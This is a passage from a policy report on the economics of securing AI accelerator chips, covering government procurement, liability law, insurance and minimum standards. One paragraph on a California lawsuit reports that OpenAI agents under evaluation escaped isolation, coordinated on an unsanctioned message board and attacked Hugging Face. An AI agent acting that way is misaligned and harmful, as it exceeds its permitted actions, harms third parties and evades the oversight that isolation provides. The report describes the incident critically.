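In 1987 a government committee ordered agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the centre adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". The centre had completed 20 evaluations across all classes by the end of 1990, and completed another 56 in the next eight years. Half of these came in 1994 and 1995, after the deadline.

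Lipner thinks the campaign worked, largely because most manufacturers put their standard operating systems through a C2 evaluation, which left agencies few unevaluated commercial systems to buy. C2 required features close to those ordinary products already had, and manufacturers sold the same product to everyone, so the protection spread well beyond the government. Walker had hoped the higher classes would spread the same way.

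It is less clear how much this improved security. Lipner leaves open whether manufacturers would have added the features anyway. When independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products did no better than others. Microsoft's Windows NT had a C2 rating, but as of 1996 the rating applied only to a computer with no network connection and disabled floppy drives. The international Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book soon afterwards.

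Meushaw and Simard write in *NetTop Eight Years Later* that in the 1990s the government market was "far too small" to influence successful vendors, and that users wouldn't pay extra for stronger assurance. Their team at the NSA therefore tried to create a private market for NetTop, a system that let one PC work safely on both Secret and Top Secret networks. The NSA licensed it to Hewlett-Packard in 2002 and later to a smaller firm, hoping that large commercial sales would bring down the price.

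Both firms sold NetTop mainly to defence and intelligence customers and earned much of their money from services, so they had little reason to make it cheaper. The NSA didn't become a big customer itself because it had outsourced its computer support, and NetTop didn't fit the terms of the contractors' bid.

### A security chip in every PC

Around 2002, Microsoft, Intel and others proposed a security chip for PCs that became the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). It might seem a better example of government purchasing creating demand. Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* (2006) reported that the US Army planned to require a TPM in all its new computers. The Department of Defense's *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007), a memo of 3 July, applied the same rule to new servers, desktops, laptops and handheld computers across the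 department. Anyone who bought a machine without a TPM when one was available had to justify it in writing.

PC makers were already fitting TPM chips, so the 2007 rule mostly confirmed what the market was doing. Route Fifty's *Presumed sensitive* (2007) reported that August that virtually all computers shipped to companies and governments contained one. The Department of Defense's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2008) also mentions that the TPM was standard on most new equipment when explaining the rule. The Army's earlier decision may have encouraged PC makers, and some large companies asked for TPMs too, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *Enterprise Security*.

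Stephen Sprague, whose company advised firms on TPMs, estimated that no more than 1% to 2% of installed chips were in use, though nobody had a reliable way to count them, according to Dark Reading's *Trusted Computing Group's hardware authentication technology pervasive, but rarely 'switched on'*. He said that most of the security chiefs and purchasing staff he met didn't know their computers had the chip. At a 2011 industry conference, nobody stood up when a speaker asked who thought the technology was ready to deploy, according to Dark Reading's *Technology now built into more than 500 million PCs*.

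Microsoft did more to change this than the Pentagon. Its *Windows 11 enables security by design from the chip to the cloud* (2021) announced that every certified Windows 11 computer would have a TPM, with several hardware-based protections on by default. PC makers could not ignore this, since nearly all of them depended on Windows. Owners of older PCs bore part of the cost, since many had to buy a new machine to get Windows 11.

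Like the early TPM, Nvidia's confidential computing is built in but optional. Requiring agencies to buy only accelerators with this feature would change almost nothing, but requiring them to switch it on, or to rent only from clouds that do, would create some demand.

### Approval for cloud services

US agencies rent much of their computing, so the government also sets conditions for cloud companies. Under FedRAMP, a programme that began in 2011, a company generally needs approval for a cloud service before federal agencies can use it. An assessor checks the service against a long list of security controls, and once one agency has accepted the result, others can reuse it.

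Approval has often taken more than a year and cost anywhere from several hundred thousand dollars to a few million. Amazon can easily bear the delay and expense, but a start-up may not be able to. In 2025 the programme began to rely more on automated evidence, and it approved more than twice as many services as in 2024. It also began prioritising AI assistants.

Amazon and Microsoft run separate cloud regions for sensitive government work, so extra protection there doesn't necessarily reach their other customers. Google has instead taken many of its ordinary data centres through the process, so its commercial customers also benefit. A cloud company can separate its customers more cheaply than a chip designer, because it only has to set aside some buildings and staff, while a chip designer needs a second version of the silicon or a way to disable part of it.

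FedRAMP also mainly covers how a company runs its service. It requires tested encryption and strict control over who can log in, but not accelerators with confidential computing.

### Security terms for military AI

Section 1512 of the US defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires a security policy for all the AI the Defense Department uses. The policy must cover counterfeit parts, data poisoning and unauthorised access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, reports that the law gave the department 180 days to write the policy, until mid-June 2026.

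Section 1513 of the FY2026 NDAA requires the Defense Department to create a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys, weighing the cost of each requirement against its benefits (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The department must then write the framework into its contract rules and its certification scheme for contractors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The rules would apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, so they could reach both laboratories and cloud companies.

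This could create demand for better hardware if the framework requires protection that only hardware can provide, such as keeping model weights safe from an intruder who controls the server. If it mainly requires policies and staff training, it will have little effect on chip vendors. *AI supply chain and security*, by the law firm Freshfields, predicts that events will follow the pattern of earlier defence cybersecurity rules. Some contractors accepted those terms without doing the work to comply, while others invested early and gained an advantage over competitors.

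The House Armed Services Committee's draft provisions for the fiscal 2027 act include a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. Pressure to deploy quickly gives officials the same reason to waive security requirements as they had in the 1980s.

### A mandate that didn't last

Civilian purchasing has recently moved away from mandates. In September 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to use only software whose producers had signed a statement that they followed secure development practices. In January 2025 President Biden ordered producers to supply evidence as well. President Trump dropped the evidence requirement in June 2025, and in January 2026 the budget office cancelled the requirement for signed statements, which it considered unproven and burdensome. Each agency can now decide whether to ask for them.

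The policy lasted less than three and a half years. A chip designer who started a major redesign in response to a similar hardware rule might have finished just as the rule ended.

If the vendor in the running example thinks there is a 50% chance that a mandate will be gone before its chip is ready, it will count only half of the government's planned purchases. To break even on average, it would need the government to plan to buy about 244,000 protected chips instead of 122,000.

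### How big a customer the government is

Government orders have created a market before. In 1962 the US government bought practically all the integrated circuits that American companies made, many of them for missiles and the Apollo programme. Tomei and colleagues use this as a case study in procurement. By 1968 the average price had fallen from about $50 to little more than $2, and private customers were buying most of the output. But these customers had their own reasons to want the circuits, and private customers never had such reasons to want the Orange Book's labels.

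The US military was still the world's most important single customer for computers in the 1980s, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger. Even so, Lipner concludes that the government was too small a market to fundamentally change how manufacturers built their products.

The US federal government's share of accelerator sales today is probably small as well. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in about $430 billion a year, at the rate reported in November 2026. The government spends a little over $100 billion a year on all its information technology, mostly to keep existing systems running. If it spent a tenth of that on accelerators, which is probably generous, it would account for just over 2% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, slightly less than the 2.5% that made the option viable in the example. A single project can make a difference at this scale. Solstice, a planned Energy Department supercomputer,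 is to have 100,000 Nvidia GPUs.

Together, governments around the world buy considerably more. In August 2025 Nvidia said it expected more than $20 billion in revenue that fiscal year from "sovereign AI", its term for national AI projects, many of which involve state-backed companies. That was roughly 9% of its revenue for the year. If half of these buyers asked for the same protection, their demand would easily justify building the option.

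Governments outside the US would first have to agree on which feature to ask for. Many of them want to depend less on foreign companies, so they might agree on confidential computing or tamper protection that guards their own data. They would be much less likely to ask for location checks that report to the US government.

The US government also has some influence through the cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and they are four of the five companies that own most AI computing capacity. If they preferred to buy one type of chip for all their data centres, a rule for the Pentagon's machines could affect a large part of the market. But $9 billion over several years is small compared with what these companies earn from other customers, and they already know how to keep government machines separate.

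### Promising to buy in advance

A government can make its demand more believable with an *advance purchase commitment*, a contract to buy a set quantity at a set price if a product passes an agreed test. Britain's scheme to find the first customers for CHERI isn't such a commitment, because it doesn't guarantee any orders.

In the best-known example, five countries and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in 2009 to raise the price manufacturers would receive for supplying pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. Deliveries began the next year. Two companies already had suitable vaccines in late development, so the scheme is better evidence that a commitment can expand production than that it can spur invention.

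Suppose there is a 30% chance that the design in the running example will fail. A grant would have to be $137 million for the vendor to break even on average, and the government would lose the money if the design failed. With a purchase commitment, the government would have to promise to buy about 217,000 protected chips. It would pay $217 million extra if the design worked and nothing if it failed, which averages $152 million. That is $15 million more than the grant, but the government would get protected chips for its money.

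However, only about 6% of all the chips would have the protection. To reach the rest, the government could pay for units that other people use, as the vaccine donors did. That would amount to a subsidy on every chip, which would cost at least $700 million.

The hard part is writing the test a product must pass, because resistance to a skilled attacker is difficult to measure. The Orange Book had to specify years in advance what a secure computer should do, and it called for features that most customers never wanted. A narrower goal would be safer, such as an enclosure that several independent teams, each with six months and a fixed budget, fail to open without leaving a trace.

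Vendors would also want the promise in a binding contract, since the next administration could withdraw a policy memo. US agencies generally can't commit money that Congress has not yet appropriated, so a promise covering the years it takes to develop a chip would probably require a new law.

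## Liability for harm

Under a purchase commitment, taxpayers pay for protection, whereas liability law can make the vendor pay for harm caused by leaving it out. If outsiders can recover their losses from the vendor in court, the vendor has a financial reason to prevent that harm even if no customer asks.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than the courts require. Under *strict liability*, it pays for harm from a defective product whether or not it was careless. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economic theory, shows that in a simple case the two rules lead to the same precautions. Let x be what the company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident and h the harm. The total cost to society is

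x + p(x)h.

Under strict liability the company pays this whole sum, so it chooses the x that minimizes it. Under negligence, if courts require that same x, complying costs the company less than falling short and paying damages.

In the running example, the protection costs $140 per chip, including design, and prevents $150 of harm to outsiders. A court that knew both figures would find the vendor negligent for leaving it out. But if the vendor convinced the court that the protection cost $160, the vendor would owe nothing. Under strict liability, the court only has to measure the harm.

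Under a negligence rule, a vendor that meets the standard of care pays nothing for the harm its chips still cause, so it sells more of them than it would under strict liability. Shavell notes that the same problem affects any behavior courts find hard to include in the standard, such as research. A vendor has little reason to invent a better tamper sensor if courts will judge it by the sensors that already exist.

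Lawyers have long debated which liability rule should apply to software, and DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) finds little sign of agreement. Outside product cases, courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell's *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) rejects the requirement that the activity be uncommon. That requirement would also count against applying strict liability to data centres.

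### How much the vendor expects to pay

Victims rarely recover everything they lose. The vendor in the running example fits the protection to every chip only if it expects to pay at least $140 of each $150 of harm, or 93%. If victims recover 60%, the vendor expects to pay $90 in damages per chip when it leaves the protection out. That is less than the $100 it would spend on fitting the protection, so it would still leave it out even if a grant covered the whole cost of the design.

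Liability works much better when the vendor can reuse parts it has already developed for confidential computing.

| | New design | Reused parts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of protecting every chip | $140 per chip | $30 per chip |
| Share of the harm the vendor must expect to pay | 93% | 27% |
| Vendor's gain from protecting every chip if it pays 60% | −$250m | +$243m |

The last two figures for reused parts are adjusted for the $48 million the vendor would otherwise earn by selling the protection as an option. At 60%, the vendor would still fit the protection to every chip. Neither its customers nor a modest government order would lead it to do so.

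Courts could also raise damages to make up for the cases that never reach them. Shavell shows that if a company pays for only a share q of the harm it does, multiplying damages by 1/q restores the right incentive. If q is 60%, the vendor would pay $250 for each $150 of harm that a court holds it liable for. American courts can award punitive damages, but they generally do so to punish outrageous conduct, not to correct for missing lawsuits.

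Negligence can sometimes get vendors to fit protection at a lower rate of recovery than strict liability requires. Suppose protection costs $140 per chip and reduces the average harm from $200 to $50. Under negligence, a vendor that fits it is not liable for the remaining $50, so it complies once it expects to pay 70% of the damages (0.7 × $200 = $140). Under strict liability, it is still liable for that $50, so the threshold is 93% ($140 / $150). The thresholds are equal if courts applying negligence award only the $150 that the protection would have prevented. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, likewise find negligence superior only under some conditions.

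### When liability works better than regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares lawsuits after an accident with rules that apply before one. Liability works better when companies understand the risk better than a regulator does, can pay for the harm, and are likely to be sued. Administrative costs also affect which approach is better.

Chip vendors know far more about their own designs than any regulator does, and they keep much of that information secret. Liability would let their engineers choose the best protection instead of following an official's specification. But intelligence agencies probably know more than a chipmaker about how a hostile state would steal a model, and export officials know more about smuggling, so the case for regulation is stronger for those risks.

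Many of the worst harms are unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. If a foreign agency copies a model unnoticed and uses it to attack a power company, the company may never learn that the model was involved, let alone which server it came from. Small losses spread across many people also tend to go uncompensated. An attack that cost a million people $20 each would do $20 million of harm, but nobody would hire a lawyer over $20, so the victims would need a class action.

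Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell's survey cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. If outsiders recovered $450 million in the running example, legal costs might add another $450 million. But lawsuits mostly cost money only when something goes wrong, while regulators cost money every year.

### Harm larger than the company's assets

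Nvidia could pay for most ordinary breaches, but in a catastrophe a company can't lose more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when potential damages exceed an injurer's assets.

Suppose the $750 million of expected harm in the running example is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $750 billion disaster. A vendor with assets of $100 billion would expect to pay only $100 million, or $20 per chip, so it would leave out the protection. Liability would change its decision only if its assets reached $700 billion. Multiplying the damages wouldn't help, since the vendor couldn't pay even the original sum.

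Smaller cloud companies reach this limit much sooner. Some have borrowed against their most valuable property, their GPUs, so lenders would have first claim on it. A shell company that smuggles chips and then vanishes has nothing for a court to seize.

Governments can require companies to hold minimum assets or insurance, an approach that Shavell (2005) examines. Each American nuclear operator, for example, has to carry about $500 million of private insurance and contribute to a common fund after a serious accident at any plant. A similar fund for AI data centres would give each operator a financial stake in the others' security. But requiring enough assets to cover the worst imaginable harm would keep nearly every company out of the market.

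### Long causal chains and other people's crimes

Someone harmed by an attack using a stolen model might have to prove that a chip was defective, that the defect let the thief in, that the thief took the weights, and that the attack relied on them. If the victim had an independent 80% chance of proving each step in court, the claim would succeed only 41% of the time. To reach the 93% that the vendor's decision depends on, the chance for each step would have to be about 98%.

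The thief's crime gives the vendor another defence. In American law, a stranger's deliberate crime can release an earlier careless party from responsibility, but usually not if the precaution should have prevented that kind of crime. A chip's security module exists to stop intruders, so the vendor would struggle to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable. It could more plausibly argue that it could not have foreseen what the thief did with the model a year later.

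Schneier, in *Information Security and Externalities*, proposes dividing responsibility among the software vendor, the person who wrote the attack tool, the attacker and the network owner, who he says bears the entire cost today. Dividing it would be fairer, but attackers are often abroad or unidentified, so the vendor and the network owner would probably have to cover the attackers' share or leave victims without it.

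Contracts protect vendors from liability to their own customers. Healey and colleagues point out that users typically waive a software company's liability when they accept its terms of service, and Lawfare's *Bad Code* discusses court decisions that interpret such agreements against users. These terms don't bind outside victims, who never agreed to them, but they could stop a laboratory that had compensated those victims from recovering the money from its cloud company or chip vendor.

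Whether the law holds the laboratory or the chip vendor liable matters if the laboratory can't afford the damages, and so has little reason to buy the right chip, or can't tell whether the protection works, and so knows too little to choose it. Otherwise, in theory, it matters little, because a liable laboratory would pay the vendor for better protection.

### Paying for losses or paying for patches

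A software vendor's liability can cover users' costs of installing patches instead of their losses from attacks. *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security* (August and Tunca, 2011) compares these two forms of liability with a government standard for security during development. In the paper, liability for losses applies to *zero-day attacks*, which exploit a flaw before the vendor has released a patch.

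Making a software vendor pay for losses doesn't help society in the short run, when the vendor can't change how secure its software is. In the long run, when the vendor can invest in better security, the effect of liability depends on how common zero-day attacks are.

| Policy | Zero-day attacks are rare | Zero-day attacks are common |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays for losses | Can raise investment and benefit society | Ineffective |
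| Vendor pays for patching | Paying the full cost can be best for society | Paying part of the cost helps if patching is cheap |
| Government standard | Can be better than either form of liability | Less effective than partial payment for patching, unless patching is expensive |

Full compensation can also create moral hazard among users, unless courts refuse to pay careless ones.

Charging vendors for patches would also suit accelerators well, because the main harm from patching a chip is lost speed. A fix that slows a $30,000 accelerator by 10% costs its operator roughly $3,300 in extra capacity. If the vendor had to pay that, even a 5% chance of needing such a fix would cost it an expected $165 per chip, more than the protection costs in the running example. Customers could measure the slowdown and wouldn't have to prove that anyone had broken in.

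However, a vendor that paid customers only for patches would save money by not issuing one. Some hardware flaws, such as the weakness in Intel's memory encryption, have no patch. Because the payments would go to customers, they would protect outsiders only from flaws that also threatened customers.

### The Spectre and Meltdown suits

American courts have so far given chipmakers little reason to fear liability for security flaws. After researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown in January 2018, buyers sued Intel, AMD and Apple, claiming that they had overpaid for insecure chips and that the fixes slowed the chips down. The Intel suits covered processors going back to 2006 and took nearly five years, according to Williams & Connolly (2023), Intel's law firm.

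The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of every claim over security flaws in Intel's processors in *In re Intel Corp. CPU Marketing, Sales Practices and Products Liability Litigation* (2023). Under the California law the court applied, a seller has to disclose only defects that are central to what the product does. The judges accepted that security might well matter to buyers. But the processors had never stopped working as the "brains" of their computers, so Intel had no duty to disclose the flaws.

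The judges also found no plausible claim that the harm from slower processors outweighed the benefit of the patches. In *Hauck v. Advanced Micro Devices, Inc* (2020), the Ninth Circuit gave little weight to a flaw that nobody had yet exploited. The same court rejected the Apple suit in September 2023, in a split decision, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Suit Against Apple For IDevices’ Defects, Slowdown* (2023).

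Buyers' claims that Intel kept selling processors after researchers privately told it about the flaws lasted longer. They survived three attempts to dismiss them before failing in July 2022, as Inside Class Actions' *Court Dismisses Class Claims Related to Cyber Vulnerability Embargo* (2022) recounts. Vendors commonly keep a flaw secret until they have a fix, so attackers don't learn of it first. A ruling against Intel might have pushed vendors to disclose flaws too early. The trial court stressed that it was not setting a standard period for such secrecy, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Ninth Circuit Avoids Vulnerability Disclosure Precedent Following Amicus Brief*.

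A later suit, over a related flaw called Downfall that Intel acknowledged in August 2023, had a stronger factual basis. The plaintiffs had bought their processors after 2018, when this class of attack was already public. They alleged that people had warned Intel in the summer of 2018 about the part of the chip involved, that the patch slowed some tasks by up to 50%, and that their research showed an affected processor lost 85% of its value to buyers.

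In *Smith v. Intel Corporation* (2024), a judge in the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint, though he called the fraud claims "a close call". The negligence claim failed because California law generally doesn't let people recover purely financial losses through negligence. The buyers argued that the processors had worn out their computers, but the judge treated processor and computer as one product. The warranty claim failed partly because the buyers had bought from shops, not from Intel.

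The buyers tried again, arguing that a processor's central function is to run several programs safely at once. In August 2025 the judge dismissed the nationwide claims for good, because the flaw had not made the chips unusable. He let claims under the laws of Oregon, Kansas, Illinois and Minnesota continue, but only because Intel had barely argued against them (*Smith v. Intel Corporation*, Northern District of California, 2025).

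A chip that breaks is easier to sue over than one with a security flaw, because the defect affects the chip's central function. The complaint in *In re Intel Raptor Lake Processor Litigation*, for example, alleges that two generations of Intel desktop processors draw too much voltage and permanently damage themselves.

All these plaintiffs were buyers, and none said that an attacker had used the flaw against them. The cases therefore don't settle whether an outsider who hadn't bought the chip could sue the chipmaker after an attack. The outsider wouldn't need to show that the vendor should have warned its customers, but the rule against recovering purely financial losses could still defeat the claim, because most cyberattacks injure nobody and destroy no physical property.

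### The EU's new product liability rules

European law is about to become more favourable to victims. The EU's first product liability directive dates from 1985, when products were mostly physical and standalone, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). Directive 2024/2853, which replaces the 1985 directive, treats software and AI systems as products. Makers are liable for harm caused by defects, regardless of fault.

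Several of its rules address the obstacles that defeated American plaintiffs:

- **Security.** When judging whether a product is defective, a court considers its cybersecurity. Breaking a mandatory safety requirement, which could include one under the Cyber Resilience Act, creates a presumption that the product is defective.
- **Evidence.** A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.
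- **Attackers.** A maker can't reduce its liability because a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage.
- **Contracts.** A maker can't use its terms of sale to exclude liability to victims.
- **Updates.** A maker can be liable for failing to supply security updates that the product needs to stay safe.

Makers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when they sold the product, though countries may restrict this defence. It might have protected Intel for processors sold before anyone knew about Spectre, but would be much weaker for those sold afterwards.

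The directive covers component makers, so it can apply to chips. But it compensates only individuals, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property and data used only for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent would have to pay for harm to people but not for money the agent lost. A laboratory couldn't claim for stolen weights, and a bank couldn't claim for a fraud that used them. A patient injured in a cyberattack might have a claim, but would still have to connect the injury to a defect in a particular chip. A cloud company that only rents out accelerators probably doesn't count as their maker.

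EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only about a third had published draft bills by June 2026. Germany's law takes effect on 9 December and covers apps, other software and AI (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't invoke the directive against a private company and have to rely on the old law.

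The new rules apply only to products put into circulation after 8 December 2026, according to HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*. Accelerators already in data centres stay under the old rules.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive that would have covered more kinds of loss. It would have made it easier to sue careless providers and users of AI systems under national law, by giving victims access to evidence and presuming a causal link in some cases. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Even this proposal was about AI systems, not the hardware they run on.

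### American proposals and the Hugging Face suit

Recent American efforts also focus on AI developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). As described there, the act wouldn't make chip vendors or companies that rent out chips liable. It also might not make a developer liable when a thief deliberately uses a stolen model to do harm, since the action would be the thief's.

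California is testing existing law in a lawsuit against OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation the company was running. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

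The causal chain is short because OpenAI ran both the evaluation and the agents. Nobody has to trace a stolen model through several owners. The alleged failure is a failure of isolation rather than a flaw in a chip, so the suit offers little basis for claims against hardware vendors.

Liability could indirectly create demand for safety features in hardware. A laboratory that expects to pay for break-ins by its AI agents has reason to buy equipment that limits what the agents can reach, such as network hardware that blocks unapproved connections. Confidential computing would do little here, because it protects a program from the outside world but doesn't limit what the program can reach.

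### What insurers require and exclude

A company that faces liability will often insure against it, and the insurer's pricing then determines how much the company saves by investing in security. Shavell shows that if the insurer can see how careful each customer is, it charges each one a premium equal to its expected harm, and customers take the right precautions. In the running example, a fully insured vendor would save $150 in premiums by spending $140 on protection. If the insurer can't tell protected chips from unprotected ones, it charges the same for both and the saving disappears. It may then cover only part of the loss, so that the customer still has a reason to take precautions.

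Cyber insurers commonly require backups, monitoring software and a second proof of identity at login, and a customer that gives a false answer about these can lose its coverage. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy because the customer had overstated its use of such logins, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. These conditions mostly concern how a company runs its systems, not whether its chips resist attack.

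Insurers also exclude some of the losses that matter most to outsiders. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which Western governments blamed on Russia, insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck about $1.4 billion, citing war exclusions. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023. By then the Lloyd's of London market had told its insurers to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Since January 2026, standard American policy forms have also let insurers leave harm from generative AI out of general business cover.

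A shared chip makes the risk harder to insure. An insurer might have 1,000 cloud customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, it pays about $100 million in a typical year. If they all come from one flaw in a shared accelerator, it pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far larger reserves. Tomei and colleagues describe the same problem with AI models that many businesses share, and suggest that catastrophe bonds could spread extreme losses among investors. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect underwriting AI's results to become a valuable business, but they also want liability rules that make companies bear the cost of rare disasters.

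The evidence that insurance improves security is mixed. MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan of the British think tank RUSI concluded in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (2021) that insurance had improved security less than policymakers hoped. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' security questionnaires with their insurance claims. Companies that hardened their systems, for example by switching off functions they didn't need, were less than a fifth as likely to have an incident. Those companies probably differed in other ways too, and the comparison doesn't show that insurance made any company more careful.

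Insurers might be better than most buyers at judging the safety of chips, because an insurer that covered hundreds of cloud companies could pay for one thorough test of an accelerator and use the result in every policy. But it would have little reason to test for risks that its policies exclude.

### Does liability slow useful products?

A company that has to pay for accidents has a reason to design safer products, but it may leave the market if it has to pay too much. Opponents of wider liability argue that it would make vendors delay or abandon products that do far more good than harm. The economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore tested this idea on American manufacturers in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), and found that moderate liability costs were associated with more product research, and only very high costs with less.

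A chip vendor's position is closer to that of DuPont, which patients with faulty jaw implants sued in the late 1980s and early 1990s because it had supplied the few cents' worth of Teflon in each one. DuPont generally won, but its defence cost far more than it had earned from the sales, and several suppliers, which had other customers, stopped selling materials for permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that innovation in implants, which depended on those materials, fell sharply afterwards, while innovation in the materials themselves did not.

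Chip vendors likewise sell a general-purpose component and have little control over how customers use it. But they earn far more than a few cents per unit, so they are much less likely to leave a market to avoid liability. They are more likely to leave small markets, such as accelerators for hospitals, if lawsuits there are common and sales are low.

The effect of liability depends on which harms the vendor has to pay for. If it were liable only for harm that an affordable protection would have prevented, its bill in the running example would average at most $150 per chip, or 0.5% of the price of a $30,000 accelerator. If it were liable for everything people did with its chips, it could face enormous claims that no protection would reduce. It would then have reason to sell fewer chips or avoid certain customers, but no additional reason to make the chips more secure.

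## Standards, certificates and labels

Under liability, vendors must work out for themselves how to prevent harm. Governments and industry bodies can instead state in advance what a product should do. A *minimum standard* is the lowest level of quality at which a product may be sold. A certificate is a third party's finding that a product has passed an evaluation. A label gives buyers information about a product, which may be backed by a certificate or only by the seller's word.

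Certificates and labels work by informing buyers, so they help only with qualities that buyers want. In the running example, even a perfectly reliable certificate would not change the vendor's decision, because the buyers of 98% of the chips don't value the protection at all. A minimum standard can protect outsiders as well, because it applies whether or not the buyer cares.

### When a minimum standard helps

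The economist Hayne Leland (1979) showed in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* that the decline in quality Akerlof described is a general problem in markets where buyers can't judge what they are buying. A minimum standard removes the worst products. Buyers then expect better quality and offer higher prices, which brings good sellers back.

A standard doesn't have to catch every imitation to be useful. In the lemons example, honest vendors left because only 60% of claims were true. If a standard kept half the imitations off the market, that share would rise to 75%, and buyers would pay $112.50, enough for honest vendors to stay.

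But a standard also reduces supply and raises prices, and Leland found that it increases welfare only in some markets. It is more likely to do so when buyers care a lot about quality, they keep buying as the price rises, quality is cheap to provide, and a poor product is worth little to them. Accelerators meet some of these conditions, since few customers would give up a $30,000 chip because it cost $140 more. They don't meet the last one, because a chip without tamper sensors is still extremely useful to its owner.

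In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger agrees that lemons problems are widespread but not that they are enough to justify a standard. Metzger makes a different assumption about suppliers' costs and finds that quality isn't generally too low. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland himself accepted that certification would probably be better than a ban on low quality. Certification still lets people buy a cheap, uncertified product, which is an advantage when the buyer bears the risk but not when outsiders do.

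Even buyers who can judge quality may gain from a standard. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen 1991) studied sellers whose fixed costs rise with quality, as a chip designer's do. When a standard forces the lower-quality seller to improve, the products become more alike and the sellers compete harder on price. The higher-quality seller then raises its own quality to set its product apart, even though it already met the standard. Ronnen concluded that a well-chosen standard increases welfare, and that the case for one is stronger for safety products that also benefit people other than the buyer.

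The result depends on how firms compete. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, assumed that firms compete on quantity rather than price, and found that even a mild standard lowers total welfare. That assumption may fit accelerator vendors better, because they have to reserve scarce manufacturing capacity and memory long before they sell a chip. If so, the argument for a standard on accelerators has to rest mainly on buyers' inability to observe quality or on harm to outsiders.

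### What the regulator has to know

In the running example, society gains $150 million from protecting every chip, but that figure depends on the estimate of harm. If each protected chip spared outsiders only $90 of harm instead of $150, society would lose $150 million from a rule requiring the protection.

| | $150 of harm spared per chip | $90 of harm spared per chip |
|---|---|---|
| New design | +$150m | −$150m |
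| Reused parts | +$700m | +$400m |

With a new design, the rule breaks even if the harm from stolen models is $120 per chip. A regulator would have to estimate that harm quite precisely, but nobody has good data on it. If the regulator thought $150 and $90 were equally likely, imposing the rule now would gain nothing on average. Finding out the harm first would be worth up to $75 million, because the regulator could then impose the rule only if the harm was high.

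Reusing parts from confidential computing makes the regulator's decision much easier. The vendor would already sell the protection as an option, and adding it to each remaining chip would cost $20. The rule would be worthwhile if it prevented more than $20 of harm to outsiders per added chip, so the regulator could badly misjudge the harm and still make the right choice.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

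The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets the broadest minimum standard for the security of digital products. It covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU, including components sold separately, so it should cover accelerators sold to European data centres.

The main duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027. As Stanislavova (2026) explains in *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, products must then reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, have secure default settings, and protect the data they store and transmit. Manufacturers must keep track of the software components in their products, fix vulnerabilities without delay, and supply free security updates, in most cases for at least five years. This would rule out some of the neglect that security economists complain about, such as selling a device and never patching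 it.

Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and they also cover products sold before then. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, adds that a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents, except that the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

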